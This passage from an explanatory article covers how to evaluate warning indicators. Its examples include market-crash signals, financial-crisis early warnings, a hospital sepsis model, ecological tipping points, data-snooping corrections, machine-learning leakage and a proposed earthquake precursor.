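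The Molchan diagram, which the Russian seismologist Molchan proposed in 1990, avoids this by measuring how much time alarms cover. The horizontal axis is the share of time under alarm, and the vertical axis is the share of events missed. A forecaster who never raises an alarm is in the top left corner, and one who keeps a permanent alarm is in the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, because random alarms that cover 30 percent of the time catch about 30 percent of events. Lowering an indicator's threshold traces a curve from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the further the curve dips below the line, the better the indicator.

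The crash indicator's alarms cover 5.1 percent of the time and miss 10 percent of crashes. Random alarms covering the same amount of time would miss 94.9 percent. The probability gain is the hit rate divided by the share of time under alarm, here 90/5.1, or nearly 18. Multiplying the gain by the base rate gives the precision. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) expresses this relationship in terms of the diagram's two axes.

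The gain is unreliable when there are few events. *ANADEF* (2026), a study of an earthquake alarm, warns that it can become enormous when the alarms cover very little time and the sample is small. For example, just before the crash of 6 May 2010, VPIN's tick-rule reading was at a level it had exceeded on 4.3 percent of earlier days. If we count those days as time under alarm, VPIN caught one crash out of one, for a gain of about 23. But with a single event, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.6, which is worse than chance, to 23. *ANADEF* also reports the hit rate minus the share of time under alarm, a difference that cannot exceed 1.

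Random alarms, which the diagonal line represents, are also too easy to beat. Earthquakes cluster, so a forecaster can do it just by declaring an alarm after every earthquake. Kagan warns that testing against such a weak alternative biases the results. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a fairer version of the diagram that weights each place by its past rate of earthquakes, so an alarm over an active fault takes up more of the horizontal axis than one over a quiet plain.

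Zechar and Jordan (2008) made this kind of comparison in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, using a ten-year experiment in predicting Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. They scored each method by the area above its curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and averages one half for random ones. Neither a pattern-recognition method nor the US Geological Survey's national hazard map did significantly better than a smoothed map of past earthquakes. Nobody in the VPIN dispute made the equivalent comparison, which would weight each day by the risk of a crash given VIX or realised volatility.

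### When is a false alarm worth its cost?

Whether a precision of 2 percent is good enough depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Suppose a precaution costs C each time and would avoid a loss of L if the event happened. If the chance of the event is p, the precaution saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when pL is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the cost-loss rule:

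act when p > C / L

L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total damage. In 1884, Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, and Murphy suggests this may have been the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

The same alarm can justify a cheap response but not an expensive one, as these invented figures show. If an indicator has a precision of 2 percent, one alarm in 50 comes before a crash. A brokerage could respond to each alarm by keeping extra staff on duty and lowering the limits on automatic orders. If this costs $10,000 and would save $2 million in a crash, C/L is 0.5 percent, and the brokerage should do it, because over 50 alarms it would spend $500,000 and save $2 million. An exchange could respond by halting trading. If each halt costs investors $50 million and would avoid $500 million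 of losses in a crash, C/L is 10 percent, and the halts are a mistake, because over 50 alarms they would cost $2.5 billion and save $500 million.

The rule also shows that the indicator changes the decision only for people whose C/L falls between the chance of a crash on days without an alarm and the chance on days with one. In the earlier example, those chances were about 0.01 percent and 1.8 percent. If C/L is below 0.01 percent, the precaution is worth taking every day, and if C/L is above 1.8 percent, it is never worth taking.

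Halting trading at VPIN's 90th percentile would mean about 40 halt days a year. Even if VPIN caught every flash crash and one happened every ten years, only one halt day in 400 would be justified. The halts would therefore be worthwhile only if each cost less than 0.25 percent of the loss that a halt could avoid in a crash.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately, but people may stop responding after too many false ones. If they do, the harm from a false alarm includes a weaker response to the next warning.

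A controlled experiment on salting icy roads supports this, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Some participants received advice on whether to salt, based on the chance of freezing. At what the researchers considered the normative level, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64 percent) were false alarms. Another group received more cautious advice, and 38 of its 56 recommendations (68 percent) were false alarms. This added two correct recommendations and nine false alarms. The second group trusted the advice less and was less likely to follow it, although the effect was moderate.

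Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. However, they did not observe whether people had taken shelter.

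Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done within a month of a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, they report that 74 percent of US tornado warnings over five years were false, and that people in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to protect themselves. Those people did not think false alarms were more common, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have changed their behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relationship in the southeastern United States. People there who believed false alarms were frequent were more likely to take shelter.

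The problem is clearer in hospitals, where alarms sound far more often. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms from patient monitors were false. Intensive care nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore them or switch them off. US regulators have linked this alarm fatigue to patient deaths.

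In the largest study of behaviour, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air raid alerts. People moved quickly after an alert in the first months, but much less by the summer of 2022. The researchers estimate that the response to alerts prevented 35 to 45 percent of potential civilian casualties, and that a further 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

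False alarms do not seem to explain the decline, because the response also weakened among people who received more reliable alerts. People had not simply switched to basements either, since their devices' altitude changed less after later alerts than after early ones. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert. If the same is true elsewhere, spending a larger share of time under alarm weakens the response even when the alarms are accurate. However, the response was nearly twice as large on days when the government added a special nationwide warning.

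## How much warning is enough, and how should lead time be scored?

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. Suppose the load alarm on a power grid sounds at 2:00 p.m. and a blackout begins at 3:00. The operator takes 5 minutes to notice the alarm and 15 to decide what to do, and a reserve power station takes another 30 to start. That leaves 10 minutes to spare. If the station took 45 minutes to start, its power would arrive 5 minutes after the blackout began.

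useful lead time = time from alarm to event − time to notice, decide and act

The useful lead time depends on how long the response takes as well as on the indicator. The two hours that VPIN's inventors claimed for 6 May 2010 would be ample for a market maker who can cancel orders in a second, but perhaps not for a regulator who has to call a meeting before acting.

An average lead time can hide late alarms. Suppose the grid indicator gave warning of eight blackouts out of ten, with lead times of 10, 15, 20, 55, 70, 90, 120 and 1,060 minutes. The average is three hours, but an operator who needs 50 minutes could have used only five of the warnings, so the hit rate for that operator falls from 80 to 50 percent. The three late alarms count as misses, but not as false alarms, because a blackout did follow each one.

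### Longer horizons make chance hits easier

A longer horizon makes a random alarm more likely to come true, and it also raises the hit rate of any indicator, including a useless one. Suppose an indicator raises alarms in a random 5 percent of months. The chance that at least one alarm falls in the H months before a banking crisis is 1 − 0.95^H.

| Horizon | Crises preceded by a random alarm | Random alarms followed by a crisis |
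|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 2.5% |
| 24 months | 71% | 9.5% |

With the longer horizon, the indicator seems to predict most crises, and its precision almost quadruples. A reported hit rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate that random alarms would achieve over the same horizon.

The random alarms also have to come in runs as long as the real ones. If the same 5 percent of months were grouped into year-long blocks, only about 14 percent of crises would have an alarm in the 24 months before them. An indicator that often switches on and off is much more likely to give an alarm before a crisis by chance than one that stays on for a year at a time, even if both are on for the same total time.

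Another solution is to count months instead of crises, by measuring the share of pre-crisis months that were under alarm. Random alarms then score 5 percent on average at any horizon. Their precision still rises with the horizon, because more months count as pre-crisis.

### How researchers set the window for financial crises

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring several indicators, such as exports, and treating any that crosses its threshold as a signal that a currency crisis may occur within 24 months. Bespalova later selected indicators of this kind using data from 1975 to 1995 and tested them on data from 1996 to 2002, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises*. Only four had predictive value in both periods.

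Researchers use long windows partly because they do not expect to predict the date of a crisis. Gabriele, an economist at the European Stability Mechanism, explains that unpredictable shocks usually trigger crises, so an early-warning system tries to detect when the system is vulnerable to a shock. Similarly, an overloaded grid is vulnerable to a blackout, and a tree touching a line can trigger one. But with a plain 24-month window, an alarm one month before the crisis counts as much as one 20 months before, when there was still time to act.

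Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, argued that researchers should judge an indicator by whether a policymaker could use it. In their 2014 work they required signals to come between six quarters and five years before a crisis, as Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy (2024) explain in *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*. They set the six-quarter minimum because policy responses take time to work. For example, policymakers can make banks hold more capital during a boom, but international rules give banks a year to build it up. Policymakers also tend to wait for a trend before acting.

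Data also arrive late, and the first figures may be less reliable than later ones. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* tested predictions for eight countries from 2010 to 2014 and found that early estimates gave worse warnings than the most recently available figures. A test that uses today's revised statistics can therefore credit an indicator with a warning that nobody could have seen at the time.

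The five-year upper limit exists because acting early also has drawbacks. Spain, for example, introduced a rule in 2000 that made banks set money aside in good times, then weakened it in 2004, partly because the banks objected.

Which indicator is best depends on how much warning policymakers need. Drehmann and Juselius compared the credit gap, which is how far private debt relative to GDP is above its long-run trend, with the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. They scored both by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means no skill:

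| Time before the crisis | Debt service ratio | Credit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 quarters | About 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| 6 to 10 quarters | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

The debt service ratio is a nearly perfect indicator in the last year before a crisis, but by then it may be too late to do much. The credit gap performs about equally well throughout the five years before a crisis, and Drehmann and Juselius found it the better indicator at long horizons.

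They also required signals to be stable, since a policymaker who sees an alarm switch off may conclude that the danger has passed. House prices fail this test because they rise during a boom but often slow or fall shortly before the crisis. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) points out that this looks just like a welcome correction.

Aldasoro and his co-authors use a horizon of 12 quarters. They note that one could leave out the last year because it would be too late for major preventive steps. Their scoring also shows how a long window can raise an indicator's score. They count a crisis as predicted if the indicator was above its threshold during the 12 quarters before it, but count false alarms quarter by quarter. Suppose an indicator is above its threshold in a random 10 percent of quarters. Its false alarm rate is 10 percent, but if one quarter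 above the threshold is enough for a hit, its hit rate is 72 percent. The credit gap changes slowly, so it should benefit much less, but a fast-moving indicator could score well without any predictive skill.

In a newer comparison, Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy extended the debt service ratio back to 1920 for ten countries. These are the ROC areas for 1920 to 2023:

| Years before the crisis | Debt service ratio | Three-year growth in debt relative to GDP | Debt relative to GDP |
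|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The debt service ratio is almost as accurate three years ahead as one year ahead, which is encouraging for anyone who needs time to act. But its scores are well below those from the sample that began in 1980, and between 1920 and 1938 debt growth scored higher three years ahead (0.73 against 0.65). The researchers also measured each country's ratio against its average for the whole sample, which nobody could have known in 1928 because it includes later years.

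Researchers disagree about whether machine learning gives better warnings than standard regressions. Du Plessis's *A Horse Race of Machine‐Learning Methods to Predict Banking Crises* compared 13 methods on 19 countries and found that random forests, which average many decision trees, predicted best, including for periods not used in training. The paper ranked the methods by forecast error and ROC area, and neither score by itself shows how early a warning came.

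### What should happen to the months after a crisis?

Banking researchers usually leave out some of the time after a crisis begins. Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy drop the two years after each one. Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) count the three years before a crisis as the warning period, and exclude the crisis years and the three years after to avoid "post-crisis bias".

This makes sense because a crisis changes the indicators. In the United States during the Great Depression, debt rose relative to GDP because output collapsed, not because people had borrowed more. Counting those readings as false alarms would be unfair, and counting them as successful warnings would be worse, because the crisis had already started.

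But leaving them out makes the record incomplete. If a country has a crisis every 20 years and each lasts two years, Huynh and Uebelmesser's rule removes a quarter of its history. A bank supervisor still has to work during those years, without knowing when the crisis will end or whether another will follow. The false alarm rate from such a study applies only to calm periods, so the supervisor also needs a rule for when to start trusting the indicator again.

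Both BIS studies also exclude crises that came from abroad, such as Sweden's in 2008, and Aldasoro and colleagues treat Switzerland's the same way. This is reasonable for testing the theory, because measures of domestic borrowing cannot be expected to predict such crises. But a Swiss supervisor still faced a banking crisis without a warning in 2008, so a hit rate that leaves it out is too high for that supervisor's purposes.

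### The sepsis alerts that came after the doctors

In hospitals, an alarm has to come before staff recognise the problem themselves. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, sells a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The score reached the alert level in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Of the 843 it caught, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. Only the other 183, about one in 38 of the stays with an alert, were treated late.

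Epic's own analysis had been more favourable. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on too imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

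| Predictions counted | ROC area | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who would develop sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection.

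That explains only part of the decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders, and its ROC area also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because less information is available. Epic's model fell by 0.15 and the simple one by 0.09, which suggests that most of Epic's decline came from the earlier cut-off and the rest from its reliance on doctors' decisions. An order for a lactate test also doesn't prove that a doctor suspected sepsis, but when the researchers used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, Epic's model still reached only 0.55.

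The definition of the event can create a false lead time too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that warned four hours before the patient met that definition would have alerted them three hours after the average time they chose. The clinicians may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

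Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found ROC areas between 0.82 and 0.92, but also low precision and a heavy alert burden. Results still depend heavily on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an ROC area of 0.86 and precision of 14.5 percent when each patient counted once, but 0.62 and 4 percent when each prediction counted separately. The lower figures are more relevant to a nurse who has to judge a single alert.

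### What if people act on the warning?

A successful response to alarms can make a good indicator look bad, even though the indicator is as good as before. In the invented grid record, the indicator raised 107 alarms, and 8 of the 10 blackouts followed an alarm. Suppose operators start cutting the load after every alarm, which prevents 6 of those 8 blackouts. Only 2 of the 107 alarms now come before a blackout, so precision falls from 7.5 to 1.9 percent. Four blackouts remain, two of them without an alarm, so the hit rate falls from 80 to 50 percent.

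A warning can also cause the event it predicts. For example, market makers who see a toxicity alarm may withdraw and cause the crash. Suppose the same table described a market, and withdrawals turned 5 of the 99 false alarms into crashes. Precision would rise to 12 percent and the hit rate to 87 percent, although the alarms had caused a third of the crashes.

The simplest way to avoid both problems is a silent trial, in which the indicator runs for a while without being shown to anyone who could respond. The 2021 Michigan study came close to this by excluding stays in which staff could have received an alert. Kamran and colleagues included such stays, but they cite the Michigan study's similar results as a reason to think that alerts had not distorted their own. A silent trial becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives.

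After that, operators can stage their response. At 90 percent load they might only measure how far the lines are sagging, which does not change the risk, and start cutting the load at 95 percent. The alarms between 90 and 95 percent would still show how often blackouts follow when nobody intervenes, but only for loads in that range. If a short delay is safe, operators could choose at random between acting immediately and waiting, then compare the results.

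For each alarm, the log should give the reading, the time, who saw it, and what they did and when. It should also include an estimate of the danger, made before the outcome was known. Otherwise, when no failure follows an alarm, no one can check whether the response prevented a disaster or there was never any danger.

It also helps to measure an outcome that the response to a warning does not prevent. Extra capital helps a bank survive losses but does not stop its borrowers from defaulting, so researchers can still count bad loans after a warning even if no bank fails. Tornado warnings are easier to test because taking shelter does not stop the tornado.

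Comparing outcomes with and without alerts tests the alert and the response together, rather than the prediction alone. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence of its sepsis model's positive effect on patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how soon patients received antibiotics. Alerts could help patients just by making nurses check on them more often, even if the model chose those patients at random.

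If a warning might itself cause a crash, a regulator could calculate the indicator privately and publish it a day later, so that traders could not react to the official figure in time. This would work only if traders could not calculate the indicator themselves, and anyone with the trading data can calculate VPIN.

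## How can a search of past data produce a false precursor?

Past data can make an indicator with no predictive value look useful, even if the data are accurate. This happens when researchers study only the cases that ended in disaster, try many indicators and keep the best, or use information that nobody had at the time.

### Studying only the disasters

Some systems can shift abruptly from one stable state to another, as when algae take over a clear lake. Near such a tipping point, the forces that pull the system back to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks. Scientists call this "critical slowing down". Its two measurable signs, according to *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, are larger fluctuations (higher variance) and a stronger resemblance between each reading and the one before (higher autocorrelation).

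A simple model shows why. Suppose a lake's distance from its normal state each day is a fraction φ of the previous day's distance, plus a random shock with variance s². The correlation between consecutive days is then φ, and

variance = s² / (1 − φ²)

If half of a disturbance remains after a day, φ is 0.5 and the variance is 1.33s². If recovery slows so that 90 percent remains, φ is 0.9 and the variance rises to 5.26s², even though the shocks are no larger.

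Researchers have often tested these signs on historical collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this repeats a mistake made in a criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. Even at odds of 1 in 12 million, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one of 6 million innocent people will match. So a person who matches could still easily be innocent, even though any given innocent person is very unlikely to match.

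With early-warning indicators, the same mistake is to assume that a high hit rate means high precision. Studying only collapses creates a second problem, because some happen purely by chance. Boettiger and Hastings asked what the record looks like just before those collapses.

They simulated a population that grows when it is large but dies out if it falls too low. With the parameters they plot, it hovers around 500 and is doomed below about 250. They held all the conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point and there was nothing for an indicator to detect. Even so, a run of bad luck wiped it out in 266 simulations. (The paper gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the share that collapsed is unclear.)

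For each collapse, they took the data from just before the population crossed the fatal threshold and calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of readings in which the later reading is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For the readings 3, 5, 4 and 6, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.67. A steady rise gives 1, and no trend gives about 0.

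Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these chance collapses than in a random sample of the simulations. The same thing happened in a second model with a different kind of population growth.

A stable population always tends to return toward 500. To reach 250, it needs many downward steps close together, since a slow decline would probably reverse. This run of steps in the same direction raises autocorrelation, and it takes the population far from its average, which raises variance. Both increases are real, but the unlucky run causes them even though recovery has not slowed.

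The collapse of these populations does not show that the indicator was right. When it gave its warning, the pull back toward 500 was as strong as ever, and most populations in that position would have recovered. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings point out that any large chance excursion can produce the same signs, whether or not a collapse follows. A researcher who collects only collapses will miss the excursions that ended in recovery.

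Cutting off the data before the final plunge would remove the bias, but choosing where to cut requires knowing the system's true equilibrium. Cutting too early would also weaken the signal from a system that was actually approaching a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a model that tests for one specific pattern of approach to a tipping point. It gave no false signals in the 266 collapses, though they warn that it isn't immune to the bias.

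The better remedy is to include the cases that did not collapse. Laboratory researchers can keep many identical populations and stress only some of them. Field researchers can follow a whole group from the start. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) did this with honey bee colonies, testing whether the signs distinguished those that later collapsed from those that survived. It found that the signs gave beekeepers no usable warning.

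Even a complete set of cases may show that the theory doesn't apply. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signs but never have the kind of transition those signs are supposed to predict. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that fairly simple ecological models can collapse without the usual signs.

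Researchers also chose to study the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because of its outcome. A large fall in prices usually involves a stretch of one-sided trading, whether or not the market was fragile beforehand, so finding such trading shortly before one crash is weak evidence of fragility.

### Trying many indicators

At 2:30 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, VPIN was at a level it had exceeded on 4.3 percent of earlier days. If VPIN were the only indicator anyone had considered, that would be mildly interesting. But suppose researchers had tried several independent indicators, none of which had any connection with crashes. The chance that at least one of k such indicators does this well is 1 − 0.957^k:

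| Useless indicators tried | Chance that at least one has a top-4.3-percent reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

After 16 tries, the chance of finding a result like VPIN's is about 50%. The number of tries has to include indicators that other people tested and never published, so nobody can know it exactly.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tries. To keep the risk of any false discovery among 16 indicators at 5 percent, each one has to pass a test at the 0.3 percent level. VPIN would pass only if it had exceeded its pre-crash reading on at most one of the roughly 600 earlier days, but it did so on 26.

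This correction is too strict when the indicators are similar. The 16,000 combinations of VPIN settings that the Berkeley group tried, for example, are versions of one formula and tend to rise and fall together, so they amount to far fewer than 16,000 independent tries. The economist Halbert White developed a test that allows for the overlap. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, explains that the problem is almost unavoidable with data over time, because there is usually only one history to analyse. His reality check uses that history to generate many artificial ones. Suppose a researcher has tried 16 indicators for forecasting volatility, and the best reduced the average error by 3 percent compared with VIX:

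1. List all 16 indicators, including the ones the researcher gave up on. For each day, calculate how much smaller each indicator's error was than the error of the VIX forecast, then average these gains over the whole period.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing random blocks of consecutive days from the real one. Using blocks keeps turbulent days together, and using the same blocks for all 16 indicators preserves the overlap between them.
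3. Recalculate each indicator's average gain in the artificial history and subtract its gain in the real one. This represents a world in which no indicator is truly better than VIX, so any remaining gain is luck.
4. Record the largest of the 16 lucky gains.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the largest lucky gain is at least 3 percent.

If that happens in 2,800 of 10,000 artificial histories, the p-value is 0.28, so luck could easily explain the best indicator's result. The p-value is reliable only if the list in the first step is complete. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the test to a century of daily Dow Jones prices. They expanded an earlier study's set of 26 trading rules to represent the wider universe of rules from which those 26 had come.

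Adding poor and irrelevant models can make White's test less likely to detect a good one, as nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011) describes. Suppose 15 of the 16 indicators are very poor and erratic. The third step treats each of them as if it were as good as VIX on average, so their swings often produce large gains by luck, and a good sixteenth indicator no longer stands out.

Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each gain by its own typical variation so that an erratic indicator doesn't dominate. It also leaves clearly inferior indicators with their poor averages instead of raising them to the level of the benchmark, so they rarely produce the largest gain.

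### Does the winner keep winning?

Another approach is to check whether the indicator that does best in one part of the data also does well in the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) develops a systematic version of this check for investment strategies. A backtest is a trial of a strategy on past data, and overfitting means adapting the strategy to chance patterns in that data. Marcos López de Prado, who co-invented VPIN, co-wrote the paper.

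The method can be followed by hand with three invented settings of an indicator and a score for each year, where higher is better:

| Setting | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Settings A and B tie for the highest total over the four years, with 22 points each. If we choose the best setting using only 2007 and 2009, A wins easily with 17 points, but it comes last in 2008 and 2010 with 5. We can divide the four years into one pair for choosing and one for checking in six ways. In five of them, the winner comes last in the checking pair and so falls below the median setting. The probability of backtest overfitting is therefore 5 in 6, or 83 percent.

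Real applications use more blocks of data, and 16 blocks give 12,870 ways to choose half of them. The winner should fall below the median about half the time if the settings differ only by luck, but seldom if one setting is truly better.

The usual, simpler safeguard is to hold out part of the data for a final test, but Bailey and colleagues consider it unreliable for backtests. The result can depend heavily on which years the researcher held out. A researcher who dislikes the result can also change the settings and try again, but the held-out years are then no longer unseen data.

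A low probability of overfitting does not show that the winner beats VIX, because the method compares the settings only with one another. It also can't support a claim about a single crash, because if only one of 16 blocks contains a crash, that crash can't be in both the half used for choosing and the half used for checking. The reality check has the same limitation, since its artificial histories can only repeat that one crash or leave it out. These methods work for volatility, which researchers can measure every day, but no calculation can make up for having data on only one crash.

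### Using information from the future

Some of the splits in the example above use 2009 and 2010 to choose a setting and then score it on 2007 and 2008. That is acceptable for measuring how much the choice depended on luck, but no forecaster could have made those predictions. Using later information in a supposed forecast is called look-ahead.

Information that wasn't available at the time can enter the search through revised statistics, as with the currency-crisis models that did worse on early estimates, or through the alarm threshold. Suppose the peak load on a power grid rises steadily from 70 to 90 percent of capacity over nineteen years. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of the whole record, it is 88 percent, and all the alarms come in the last two years. If the blackouts also came then, the indicator looks excellent. But an operator at the end of the fifth year would have had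 only five years of data and calculated a threshold of about 75 percent. The load would have stayed above that threshold from then on, so the alarm would have been on continuously.

VPIN's inventors did something similar when they ranked readings from May 2010 against a sample that ran to June 2011, though this apparently had little effect. Recalculating the threshold at each date, using only the data available by then, avoids the problem.

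Machine learning offers more ways to make this mistake. A program learns from a training set, and researchers score it on a separate test set. Leakage occurs when the way they collected or prepared the data gives the program clues it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. That is a lower bound, because most of the reviews checked only the papers' text, not their code.

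Several of the types they describe could easily affect a warning indicator:

- Researchers choose the most promising predictors using all the data, then split it into training and test sets. The predictors have already passed the test by the time it begins.
- The program learns from later years and is scored on earlier ones.
- A predictor is a disguised version of the outcome. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
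- The test leaves out the hard cases. A study of autism excluded borderline cases, which are often the most difficult to diagnose.

### The civil-war models

Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. Their search found 124 papers. Only 12 of these predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data.

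Of the 12 papers, only the four that claimed complex models were better contained errors. Three mishandled missing data, such as unrecorded national incomes, which researchers commonly replace with estimates. One calculated the estimates for the training and test sets together, and the other two misused a data set that already contained such estimates. If the estimates are calculated from data that include which countries later had wars, those countries may get similar values, which the model can then use to identify them. The fourth paper used predictors that were proxies for war itself.

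Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers from leading political science journals. In three of them, the complex models then did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, the advantage in ROC area shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

Leakage makes results look better than they are, so it isn't surprising that the errors were in the papers with the most impressive results. The 12 papers may not represent the other 112, and researchers who share their code may well be more careful than average. The reanalysis shows that complex models had no real advantage over a simple benchmark, not that civil wars are unpredictable.

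Nine of the 12 papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the paper.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and methods to expose leakage. Answering them would have revealed the errors in all four papers, though Kapoor and Narayanan already knew the errors when they checked. Alternatively, an independent group can keep the test data secret until the models are final, as is common in prediction contests.

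### A two-hour warning before earthquakes?

In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in the journal *Science* that faults seem to start slipping slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. They examined GPS station positions, recorded every five minutes, for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The movement was too small to see before a single earthquake, so they added up 3,026 station records.

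For each station, they calculated which way the ground should move if the fault had begun to slip at the point where the earthquake later started. They then multiplied the expected movement by the recorded movement. The product is positive when the two point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Random errors should cancel out when the products are added up. Instead, the total rose in the last two hours, and its final smoothed value was 1.82 times the highest value in the previous 46 hours.

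They repeated the analysis 100,000 times with random periods to see how often this would happen by chance. Only 0.03 percent of the repetitions showed both as high a ratio and as long a continuous rise.

The study could not have worked as a forecast, because the calculation needs the place and direction of the coming slip. Roland Bürgmann of the University of California, Berkeley, told Owen (2023), in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, that the researchers had to know when, where and how big the earthquakes were. Using that knowledge is legitimate in a study of how earthquakes begin. Bletery estimated that instruments would have to be about 50 times more sensitive to detect the signal before a single earthquake, according to Space.com's *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*.

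Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon published a different explanation online. Errors shared by GPS stations in the same region, such as those caused by slightly wrong satellite positions, can make a whole network appear to move together. When Bradley and Hubbard removed the shared movement, the signal disappeared. Shared errors also mean that the 3,026 records provide much less evidence than the same number of independent records would. One earthquake in Baja California accounted for nearly a fifth of the total weight. The signal became much weaker without the three most heavily weighted earthquakes, though those were also the best recorded.

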